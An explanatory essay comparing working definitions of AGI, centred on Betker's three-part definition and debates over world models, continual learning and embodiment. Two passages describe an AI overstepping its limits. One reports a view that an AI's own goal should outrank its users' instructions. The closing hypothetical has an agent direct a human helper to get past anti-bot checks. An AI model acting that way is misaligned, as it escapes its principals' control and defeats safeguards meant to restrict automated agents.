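# Working definitions of AGI: interaction with an environment, fast world models and slow reasoning

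## What a working definition of AGI is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with broad ability, as opposed to skill at a few tasks. A spam filter is narrow, whereas a person can both cook a meal and file a tax return. Researchers disagree about how to make the definition more precise. Some require human-level ability at nearly everything, others count only paid work, and others insist on particular machinery inside the system. A few think the term refers to nothing real. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people, let alone machines.

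The disagreement causes practical problems. A laboratory that wants to build AGI needs to know what to build, and a legislator who wants to regulate it needs to know which systems the law covers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Jensen Huang of Nvidia nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI named a definition, test or threshold when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here.

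Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. For "AI", that is roughly "whatever AI researchers do", which helps a journal editor decide whether a submission is in scope but is useless as a research goal. A working definition prescribes how to use the word. A researcher or team adopts one to state what they are trying to build, and others may or may not follow. Wang thinks researchers who dismiss the debate over definitions as a waste of time still have a working definition, which shows in the goals and tests they choose.

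### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each side would feel pressure to arm first. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation. This definition combines a system's internal properties with its abilities.

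The phrase spread only after other people came up with it independently. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level ability, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but scholars usually cite it as 2007. An alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel admits that the new term is also imperfect, since no real intelligence is totally general.

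The editors wanted to revive the original aim of the field's founders, who in the 1950s had hoped for machines comparable to the human mind as a whole. In Wang's account, ambitious projects such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation programme missed their declared goals, and mainstream researchers retreated to practical problems that they could solve. Talk of "thinking machines" became close to taboo. Goertzel remembers people treating anyone who raised the subject as "a nutcase", Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the new term was partly a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

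Not everyone in the field welcomed the term. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School, calls it "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited goals, though some of those goals, such as game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Wang's history supports her account of the division, since many AGI researchers did believe that conventional AI was heading in the wrong direction. Her point about limited goals also applies to the systems that people now most often propose as AGI, which grew out of training on one specific task, predicting the next word of a text.

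The meaning of AGI has since changed. Mitchell notes that common definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer once it became clear how badly machines handled physical objects. Musser describes how people have also come to conflate "general" with "superhuman", though the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were already general, although they were barely articulate.

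### Agents, policies and two speeds of thought

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its *environment* and acts on it. The environment may be a flat for a robot vacuum cleaner, or a video game or computer desktop for other agents. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations and goals into actions. "If the bumper touches something, back up and turn" is a crude policy that an engineer could write, but an agent can also learn its policy from experience.

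A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and often images and sound. On its own, it continues the passage it is given. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to something it can observe and change, such as a web browser, and running it in a loop. The model serves as the agent's policy, receiving the current page, producing a command, and then receiving the resulting page.

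The other pair of terms comes from psychology. *Fast thinking*, or System 1, is quick, automatic judgement, such as glancing at a restaurant bill and feeling that the total is too high. *Slow reasoning*, or System 2, is deliberate, effortful thought, such as adding up the items to check. Researchers disagree about whether these are really two systems. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), for example, treats the pair as a useful metaphor for what people do, not as a description of the underlying mechanism.

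### Parts or performance

A chess program that beats grandmasters is better at chess than a woman who learned the game last winter and loses to most of her club. But the program's designers built it only to play chess, while she picked up the rules in an evening, improved by thinking about her losses, and will bring some of the same habits to the next game she learns.

A *performance definition* is based only on a system's results, however it gets them. A well-known example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a definition can exclude the chess program only by including tasks that the program fails. A *component definition* lists internal parts or capacities that a system must have. If the list includes "learns new skills from experience" and the chess program cannot do that, it does not qualify,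 whatever its rating. James Betker's June 2024 definition is of this type, combining interaction with an environment, a world model and slow reasoning.

The two approaches can agree about chess programs, but they disagree about a system that does well at nearly everything while lacking one of the listed parts.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu list five measurable components, including embodied senses, built-in core directives and a layer that coordinates the rest, and they grade AGI from level one to level five by how many a system has. They object to performance definitions because a target such as "most economically valuable work" gives an engineer no guidance on what to build. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of a Google DeepMind scheme for grading systems by performance, accepts that how a system works is an important scientific question. She told Scientific American that her team chose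 to look at what systems demonstrably do because that was practical.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make a more principled objection to requiring human-like processes. Whether a machine needs such processes to get human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition that requires them assumes the answer. The same objection counts against any definition that lists required parts. A defender can reply that a working definition is partly a bet on what will matter, and that later evidence can show the bet was wrong.

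Wang sorts definitions more finely. He represents an agent as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P, S and A are the sequences of its percepts, internal states and actions. A definition of machine intelligence then specifies which aspects of a computer's triple must resemble a person's.

| Type of definition | What must be similar in person and computer | Difficulty that Wang raises |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A, all three | Rules out any mind unlike a human brain |
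| Behaviour | P and A; the states are free | Rules out an extraterrestrial that could not pass for human |
| Capability | The solutions to certain problems | No principled way to say which problems need intelligence |
| Function | The mapping from problem to solution, for each faculty such as planning or perceiving | Faculties that researchers build separately may not fit together |
| Principle | The mapping from the whole of P to the whole of A | Most people doubt that one neat principle exists |

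Behaviour and capability definitions are performance definitions. Most component definitions are closest to the function row and share its problem. Wang quotes a history of attempts to build integrated AI systems: "Component development is crucial; connecting the components is more crucial". A system could have every listed part and still not work as a whole if the parts' designers made incompatible assumptions.

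### Four criteria, and how they conflict

To choose among these definitions, Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 before trying to define probability.

A working definition of intelligence should be close to common usage. It should include ordinary human beings, exclude a program for sorting lists, and not rule out every non-human by definition. It should also draw a sharp boundary that settles whether, or to what degree, a given system qualifies, which it cannot do by relying on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". It should be fruitful, meaning that it guides design decisions, including which features of human intelligence to reproduce. Finally, it should be simple because, Wang argues, people find simpler concepts easier to use.

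The criteria for a good definition can conflict. Machine learning researchers commonly define learning as running one algorithm to produce another, the trained model. Wang grants that this definition is exact, simple and fruitful, but it is arguably narrower than what people do when they learn. Marvin Minsky's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems matches ordinary speech well, but it sets almost no boundary, because once a computer solves a problem, people tend to stop thinking that the problem needs intelligence. Wang offers no formula for such trade-offs. Researchers can compare two definitions on one criterion at a time, but how much weight to give each criterion is a subjective choice.

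Wang's own definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", shows the same tension. It is short and gives researchers a direction, but a published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly to better match how people describe animals and human experts. In Wang's terms, that reason concerns common usage.

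Definitions that list the components of AGI tend to be fruitful, since each component is something to build. They are less good at separating AGI from other systems, because "world model" and "reasoning" are no more precise than "thinking" until someone specifies how to tell whether a system has them.

### Whether outsiders could agree on the verdict

Wang writes for researchers choosing a goal. A regulator, or the parties to a contract that takes effect when AGI arrives, need a definition that can settle a public argument. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a framework for that purpose, called DAF-AGI. It has five criteria, each scored low, partial or high, with no total:

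- Competent people could turn the definition into a test and would agree on the outcome. A definition that no system could fail does not qualify.
- Breadth is part of the definition, either across domains that someone fixed before seeing the results or through transfer to conditions that the system was not prepared for.
- The definition states whether the system must set its own goals. Yes and no are both acceptable answers, but silence is not.
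- The standard of comparison is explicit. "Better than a human" could mean the median adult, a well-educated one or an expert in the field.
- The rule keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can move the threshold once the results are known.

OpenAI's charter scores "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it compares AGI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count or at what quality and cost the work must be done. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and no second rater has checked the scores. Readers who would score the definitions differently can still use the criteria.

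A sixth item is an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. Critics of the industry would start with this audit. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Aguilera Briones argues more carefully that an author's stake in the verdict doesn't make a definition false, but does weaken its claim to be a public standard.

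Aguilera Briones maps the framework onto Carnap's four requirements, as Wang does, but uses "fruitful" differently. For Wang, a fruitful definition helps people build something. In DAF-AGI, a fruitful definition supports comparable verdicts year after year, under a rule that someone accountable can revise. A list of parts might guide a laboratory well but leave a court unable to say whether a given system has them. Other purposes would change the priorities. For example, a definition meant to trigger safety measures early can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public ruling that AGI has arrived.

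## The three-part definition and the cycle it describes

James Betker worked at OpenAI when he published *General Intelligence (2024)* on his website in June 2024. He wanted to forecast when AGI would arrive (in three to five years, he thought) and first had to say what he was forecasting. He defines a generally intelligent entity as one that achieves a "special synthesis" of three things:

- A way of observing and interacting with a complex environment. Betker says this typically means embodiment, a body that senses and acts in the natural world.
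- A robust *world model* of that environment, meaning an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's own actions. It allows "quick inference with a reasonable accuracy", and Betker equates it with intuition, or System 1.
- A mechanism for "deep introspection on arbitrary topics", by which he means slow reasoning, or System 2.

One agent has to combine all three, so a laboratory running a capable robot, an accurate simulator and a good reasoning model separately would not have AGI. Betker expected the integration to take another year or two once the components were ready. He describes step by step the cycle that the integrated agent would run.

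### The cycle in a cold house

Suppose a family comes home in January to cold radiators and tells its household robot to restore the heating. The robot can see, turn valves and make phone calls. Betker's cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The agent receives an objective, in this case from the family.
2. It uses slow reasoning and its world model together to think of ways to reach the objective. The boiler may have lost power, gas or water pressure, or a part may have failed. The world model predicts what each fault would look like. Without power, for example, the display would be dark, but it is lit.
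3. It picks the best idea and builds a plan. The pressure gauge reads 0.4 bar, when 1 to 1.5 is normal, so the robot plans to let in mains water until the gauge reads 1.2, restart the boiler and check the radiators in an hour.
4. It acts on the plan.
5. It observes the result and compares it with what the world model predicted. The radiators warm up, as expected. A sealed system should also hold its pressure overnight, but by morning the gauge is back at 0.5 and the house is cold.
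6. It may update its world model. Water is escaping from this system somewhere.
7. It uses slow reasoning to change the plan, or the idea behind the plan. Instead of just topping up again, the robot looks for a leak, finds a wet patch under a bedroom radiator, closes the valves on either side of it and refills the rest of the system. Then it repeats the cycle.

The comparison in step 5 pointed to the leak because the robot had predicted a steady gauge and that prediction failed. If it had only checked whether the house was warm, it would have counted the first evening as a success.

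Researchers have since built this step into agents based on language models. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent that must predict the consequences of a candidate solution before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of its training signal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how environments respond simulated the results of its commands before running them. In a task involving a mail server, the trained model correctly predicted that changing the routing table alone would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults that table, so it turned to the list of recipients instead. It had got this prediction wrong before the training. On a set of command-line tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

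### Coherence, not success

Betker's test for general intelligence is whether an agent can "coherently execute the above cycle repeatedly over long periods of time". The heating job could easily last a week. The bedroom is still cold, the radiator valve needs a part that arrives on Thursday, and the plumber can come on Friday. Meanwhile, the robot finds an electric heater for the bedroom. If by Wednesday it is working only to keep the gauge at exactly 1.2 bar, it is no longer pursuing the objective, which the gauge reading was only a means to achieve.

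Betker cares about whether the agent can use what it knows to form a plan and keep acting towards one objective. The agent does not have to succeed. Some objectives are too hard, Betker writes, and a definition that demanded success at all of them would exclude every human. If the manufacturer has stopped making the part, for example, the robot may fail just as a good plumber would.

Betker doesn't say how to judge coherence or how long "long periods" are, and far more systems could stay coherent for an hour than for a year. Persistence also has little to do with breadth, since a thermostat can maintain one temperature for twenty years. The breadth comes from two other requirements, that the environment be complex and that the agent can reason about arbitrary topics, although Betker writes as if coherence enables an agent to attempt any objective.

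Dropping success from the test also makes it hard to exclude an agent that tirelessly attempts everything but accomplishes nothing. Betker can exclude it only by saying that its world model isn't "robust" or its inferences lack "reasonable accuracy", and he sets no threshold for either.

### Removing one part at a time

Without a way to observe and act, the robot is a chatbot. It might produce an excellent list of possible faults, but it cannot see that the gauge has dropped overnight. Someone in the family could read out the gauge and turn the valves on its instructions, but then the family would be observing and acting for it.

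Without a world model, the robot has no prediction to compare with the result. It could still try things and keep doing whatever worked, but its failed attempts could cause damage, such as a flooded kitchen. Slow reasoning is a poor substitute for a world model, because a planner needs a prediction of what each option would lead to before it can rank them.

A robot without slow reasoning might have excellent reflexes. When the gauge reads low, it tops up the water. It does this every evening, but the water is low again by morning, and the robot never works out why. Its designers could add reflexes for leaks and other common faults, but the robot would be stuck when it met a combination of faults nobody had anticipated.

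Finally, the robot could have all three parts but no cycle connecting them. Its camera records the falling gauge and its world model detects that this is unexpected, but the planner receives neither signal and continues with yesterday's plan.

### Goals, memory and learning

Betker's definition doesn't require the agent to have goals of its own, since the builder "seeds" the agent with objectives. The definition doesn't mention long-term memory. Learning after training is optional, because the agent only "might" update its world model.

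Other researchers treat all three as essential. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) surveys what language models would need to reach human-level general intelligence and names four foundations: embodiment, grounding, causality and memory. *Grounding* is the link between symbols and the things outside the symbol system that give them meaning. These four foundations overlap less with the three-part definition than one might expect.

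| | Betker | Mumuni and Mumuni |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an environment | Required, typically through a body | Embodiment is a foundation |
| Grounding | Not listed | A foundation |
| Knowledge of how the world behaves | The world model | Causality, including intuitive physics |
| Slow reasoning | Required | An ability that causality supports |
| Memory | Not listed | A foundation, and the basis of continual learning |
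| Goals | Someone else supplies them | The system needs an overarching goal of its own |

Mumuni and Mumuni call full autonomy the most important aspect of AGI. They think an autonomous system needs an intrinsic goal that takes priority over everything else, including its users' instructions. They give the example of two robots that stop to help at a traffic accident, although nobody has trained them for it or asked them to. By this standard, the heating robot should have noticed the cold before the family complained.

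Betker's position seems easier to defend. A plumber who works only when customers call is no less intelligent for that, and many people would not want a machine that ranks its own goal above their instructions. Betker's agent also has to set many smaller goals for itself, as the plumber does in deciding to look for the leak.

Memory is harder to leave out, because a robot that forgets on Wednesday which radiator it shut off on Monday cannot pursue the objective coherently. Betker's own test therefore requires a memory that lasts as long as the job. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent must explore without instructions, AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state from one request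 to the next.

That kind of memory only needs to last until the end of the task. Critics of current systems care most about a separate question, which is whether AGI also needs memory that outlasts the task, so that next winter's repair goes faster.

### Whether a system that stops learning is general

Developers usually train a language model once and then freeze its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Several AGI researchers think this disqualifies it as AGI. Joscha Bach told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel, after using Astra, said that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. These complaints are about efficiency and originality, and developers could fix both before release without enabling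 the system to learn afterwards.

Rich Sutton, a founder of the field of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, objects to the freezing itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls learning and having a goal central parts of the mind, and says people needed the phrase "continual learning" only once the field began to think of learning as a special phase. He and Javed argue that learning cannot stop because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's model of the world is therefore always an approximation, and the agent must keep correcting it for wherever it happens to be. They call this the big world hypothesis. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

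Amnesia is an awkward case for this view. Some people lose the ability to form lasting memories but can still hold a conversation and reason through a new puzzle, and few people would call their intelligence narrow. But they could hardly complete a week-long repair without written notes.

Betker replies in a side note. He suspected that the world models of 2024 were already good enough for AGI, and that they could become more robust if an agent combined slow reasoning with observation of the real world. Living things do this all the time, he writes, but AI had hardly begun to. He was answering sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who had said that AI was not yet as intelligent as a cat. Betker agreed that language models lacked some knowledge that every cat has, but thought they could acquire it this way. Learning would then result from the three parts working together, and the definition would not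 need a fourth part.

However, his phrase "update its world model" could refer to two different things. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's momentary changes of belief from slower, permanent changes to its world model. Only the permanent changes would answer Sutton. The robot changes a belief when it concludes that this house has a leak, but it changes its world model when it learns that overnight pressure loss usually means a leak, which it can use in other houses.

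### What a world model learns from acting

The closest test of Betker's suggestion is *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes LeCun. Its world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. A planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to an image of the goal. The system carries out the first few actions, observes the result and adjusts a small part of the world model to reduce the prediction error. Then it plans again with the adjusted model.

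The adjustment takes a few hundredths of a second and substantially improves success rates. In simulated mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the frozen model reached the goal 53.3% of the time with one of the two planners. The default adjustment raised this to 66.0%, and adjusting an earlier layer of the network raised it to 78.7%. In another task, the system had to push a block into position after training on only 1,000 examples of a single shape. Adjustment raised its success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, compared with 43.5% for a frozen model trained on sixteen times as many examples.

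These results support Betker's idea, but AdaJEPA has no slow reasoning beyond a numerical search over actions. At the end of each attempt, or *episode*, it also discards everything it has learned, so it carries no experience from one job to the next.

In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paused a block-pushing simulation at many points, tried nine sets of actions from each point, and compared each predicted outcome with what happened in the simulation. Part of the prediction error was the same whatever the actions, and the rest depended on them.

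The shared error may look harmless, since it doesn't change how the options compare with one another, but it moves the target. Let z be the true outcome of an action, g the goal and b the shared error, and ignore the rest. The planner then minimises

‖(z + b) − g‖ = ‖z − (g − b)‖

and so steers towards g − b instead of g. If the boiler's gauge reads 0.3 bar too high, a robot that fills the system until the gauge shows 1.2 will stop at a true pressure of 0.9.

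AdaJEPA's adjustments mostly fixed this shared error. Niu and colleagues recovered 91% of the improvement by adding only the shared part of the adjustment to the frozen model. The system had learned very little about how different actions have different effects.

Much of the correction was useless afterwards. When the researchers carried over a simple version from the previous episode, success was about 26 points lower than when a system worked out the correction afresh, and lower even than with the frozen model. The robot would make the same mistake if it subtracted 0.3 from the reading of an accurate gauge next door. Knowledge about the effects of actions was worth keeping, but it built up slowly. On a shape the model had never seen, errors about these effects barely changed after ten episodes of learning and fell by 18% after a hundred.

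The researchers therefore used two learners, a fast one that resets after every episode and a slow one that keeps what recurs across episodes. On the unfamiliar shape, the frozen model succeeded 24.7% of the time, AdaJEPA 52.0%, and the combination 77.3% after the slow learner had trained on 100 earlier episodes. Acting can make lasting improvements to a world model, as Betker expected, but only if the agent can separate what it should keep from what it should forget. None of the three parts of his definition provides that ability, which is a plausible candidate for a fourth.

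### Agents that learn on the job

An agent built on a language model can learn without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for such agents as lasting updates to their stored information, their weights or both. Changing the weights through new training risks overwriting old knowledge, a problem researchers have known about since 1989. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can learn continually through stored memory, without changes to the underlying model.

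This approach is older than Betker's post. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes Reflexion, an agent that improves within a task by giving itself feedback in words, and Voyager, which builds a library of reusable skills. Both date from 2023, so Betker somewhat understated what AI researchers had already tried.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works by giving agents long series of related tasks in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

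The researchers ran each system with and without its past experience and measured how much of the possible improvement the experience produced. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 given only the full history of its earlier work. The same model with a notepad for its own summaries reached 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 did about as well as plain history, while a more expensive one called ACE did less than half as well. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, so current ones may do better.

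Summaries can also get worse over time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) attributes this to agents repeatedly rewriting the lessons in their memory. Each rewrite starts from the last one, so small overgeneralisations accumulate. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its memory came from.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence when they compared the two routes directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored only its first attempt at each task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Average success was 28.8% without adaptation and 49.4% when the model could see records of its past attempts. Also updating the weights through reinforcement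 learning raised it to 51.6%.

Agents with the records saved time by looking fewer things up, but the records also encouraged them to skip inspecting the current task or checking their work, which they often did. A heating robot with this habit would remember last winter's leak and go straight to the bedroom without reading the gauge. The weight updates helped restore these checks, which the records alone did not do.

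In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) went further and let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model examined its graded answers, diagnosed a failure and changed the weights responsible, without the usual training procedure. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points, and over eight consecutive sessions it only went up. Smaller models in the same family either made no edits or made edits that broke them. This supports Betker's belief that self-improvement of some kind is possible with existing model designs, although Liu's model learned from graded answers rather than from acting on the world, as the cat does.

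## Interaction with an environment: whether a body is needed

Betker writes that interacting with an environment "typically" means embodiment, which allows for an agent without a body. Researchers who require contact with an environment mean one of three things. The strictest require a physical body, with sensors and a way to move or handle things. Others also accept a simulated body, such as a character that must walk round obstacles in a virtual building. The least strict accept any environment that responds to the agent's actions, including a file system or a website.

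| System | Physical body required | Simulated body also accepted | Any responsive environment accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded on most readings |
| Agent that uses a computer | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Agent that steers a character through a 3D game | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Household robot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The chatbot is a borderline case under the weakest requirement. Its replies change what the user types next, so someone could call the conversation its environment. But the user does all the observing and acting, as the family would for a heating robot without eyes or hands. The weakest requirement also includes a chess program, since the board changes with every move, so Betker needs the word "complex" to exclude it.

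Betker expected more than his definition requires. In *General Intelligence (2024)*, he leans towards three years for something that looks like "a generally intelligent, embodied agent", which he would personally call AGI. He had been using OpenAI's GPT-4o outdoors, showing it his surroundings through his phone's camera and asking it about the physical world. He found it far from perfect but surprisingly capable. He estimated that embodiment would take another one to two years and planned to spend most of his time on it.

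### Robots that consult the world

AI researchers considered bodies early on and mostly decided against them. In a 1948 paper, Alan Turing imagined a machine with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, but thought building it would be a tremendous undertaking. He recommended games and codebreaking instead, which need little contact with the outside world. He doubted a machine could learn languages, because that seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. Language models have since learned to use languages fluently from text.

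*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) recounts this history and argues that the field took the wrong approach. Rodney Brooks, who was building mobile robots at MIT, concluded that "the world is its own best model." Earlier machines, such as Shakey at SRI in the late 1960s, sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a route through the model and then moved. They were very slow, even in rooms that researchers had simplified for them and where almost nothing changed. They spent most of their computation on perception and building the model. Brooks's first robot, Allen, kept checking its sensors instead. On comparable tasks it did better than the Cart, a Stanford robot of the older type, and used much less computation.

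Brooks gives two reasons why a body is critical. First, a designer working in simulation can assume away noisy sensors and slipping wheels, but running a robot in a real building quickly shows that the assumption is wrong. In his experience, once a robot was in the world, the puzzles that had seemed to need symbolic reasoning rarely came up, and the main difficulties were in perception and action. Second, a program can define each of its symbols using other symbols, but those need definitions too, and Brooks thought that only a physical connection to the world could end this regress and give the symbols meaning.

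Both reasons rest on an argument from evolution. Perception and movement in a changing world took far longer to evolve than the activities people usually regard as intelligent, and Brooks considered them a necessary basis for higher intellect. The fact that animals evolved perception and movement first gives engineers a reason to try building them first, but it doesn't show that no other order works.

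Brooks supports the first part of Betker's definition but rejects the other two. His robots had no reasoning system and no symbols, and he thought complete internal models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. A theorem discussed in the next section counts against the idea that general agents can do without any model. Brooks also thought that most of what people do all day is routine activity rather than problem-solving. A household robot built on his 1991 principles might be excellent at routine tasks such as topping up the boiler every evening. He believed the approach could eventually cover all of intelligence, including what people call thought.

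Oren Etzioni, then at the University of Washington, agreed with Brooks that researchers should build complete agents in real environments, but disagreed about which environments count as real. *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) calls robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research and proposes using operating systems and databases as environments instead. Experiments in them are cheaper, and researchers don't have to deal with the mechanics of perception and mobility, which Etzioni considered difficult but peripheral.

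Etzioni's alternative was the softbot, or software robot. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one whose "effectors" included email and file transfer and whose "sensors" included early internet search tools such as archie and gopher. This softbot would meet only the weakest of the three requirements, as would an agent that operates a web browser today.

An operating system can expose flaws in a software agent's design much as a building can expose flaws in a robot's, because commands fail and files are not always where the plan assumed. Etzioni therefore has a good answer to the worry that researchers make simulations too easy. His case is weaker against Brooks's view that perception and movement are most of the problem, since the softbot avoids both by design.

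### What symbols refer to

A softbot can give a file name meaning by opening the file. It has no similar way to give meaning to "horse".

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad argues that a program that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position, and that its symbols mean something only because people interpret them.

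In Harnad's proposed solution, a system stores analogue copies of what its senses receive, which allow it to tell one horse from another. It also learns a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to that detector. Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. A small stock of grounded names can therefore support a large vocabulary.

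The zebra example in Harnad's paper requires eyes and a capacity to learn, but not hands or legs, although people often cite the paper as an argument for bodies. In his footnotes, Harnad sets motor skills aside, though he says they are no doubt as important as perceptual ones. He also restricts the problem to models of the human mind. If a symbol system can do everything that AI researchers want from it, he sees no reason to demand that its symbols have meanings of their own. He does propose a test that would require a body, the Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only by matching human abilities to perceive and handle objects as well as to converse.

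Applied to AGI, Harnad's argument implies that systems without grounding will eventually fail at something. His example is a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly until it gives a wrong answer about whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers can patch that error, but he expects similar errors to keep appearing indefinitely.

Harnad aimed his objection only at symbolic AI, whose programs follow explicit rules, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. He hoped that neural networks would supply the feature detectors. Language models are neural networks, but many of them trained on text, which, like a dictionary, explains words with other words. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends the objection to language models, arguing that a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols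 if its representations are connected to each other by statistical associations, and not to physical or experiential referents. Coelho Mollo and Millière, however, think a model can represent things beyond language even if it has only ever received text.

That dispute is about text. A model that also learns from photographs and sound receives some of the sensory input Harnad asked for, but still has no body.

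### Cats, housework and learner drivers

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems that can pass a bar exam lack a good model of the physical world, and that more text will not give them one. He compares them with animals and people. A cat can plan a jump onto a shelf without breaking anything, and a teenager learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice. No one has used these systems to build a robot that clears the dinner table as well as a child does. LeCun has used these comparisons for years, and repeated them in July 2026 in reply to a post by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University.

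This is mainly an argument about world models. A system that learned how objects behave by watching video would partly meet LeCun's demand, and his 2022 proposal for machine intelligence relies heavily on this kind of learning. The three comparisons support different conclusions. The domestic robot concerns what machines can do at all, while the learner driver concerns how much practice they need. The cat is a less clear comparison for AGI because it has impressive physical skills but almost none of the other abilities people expect of AGI.

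Another argument for requiring a body rests on the word "general". The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that any complete definition must include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. On this view, a system that excels at computer tasks but can't prepare food is too narrow, as a chess program is. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, and pointing to Etzioni's softbots doesn't rebut it. Whether it shows that a body is needed depends on whether the system must carry out such tasks or only understand how to.

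### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, because a digital environment can also provide grounding. They define intelligence as having four properties and ask what each one requires.

| Property | What it needs, according to Ma and Narayanan | Grounding needed? |
|---|---|---|
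| Motivation | A ranking of situations as better or worse for some goal | Yes |
| Prediction | Statistical patterns in the signal | No |
| Understanding of causality | Acting, and observing the effects, in an environment with consistent rules | Yes |
| Learning from experience | A way to judge outcomes and a way to find better ones | Yes |

In their view, none of the four requires a body. They take language models as proof that prediction doesn't even require grounding, since these models predict human language well enough to pass the Turing test. For learning, they cite programs that became superhuman at chess and Go through trial and error. For causality, they cite language models that improve when they can use tools and observe the results.

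They then imagine an agent that has all four. It is a language model that runs on a server and can browse the internet, keep files as its memory and write its own tools. Someone asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, compares the returns, and expands whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money, verifies identities and gets past checks designed to block bots, but only on the agent's instructions, and all the ideas must come from the agent.

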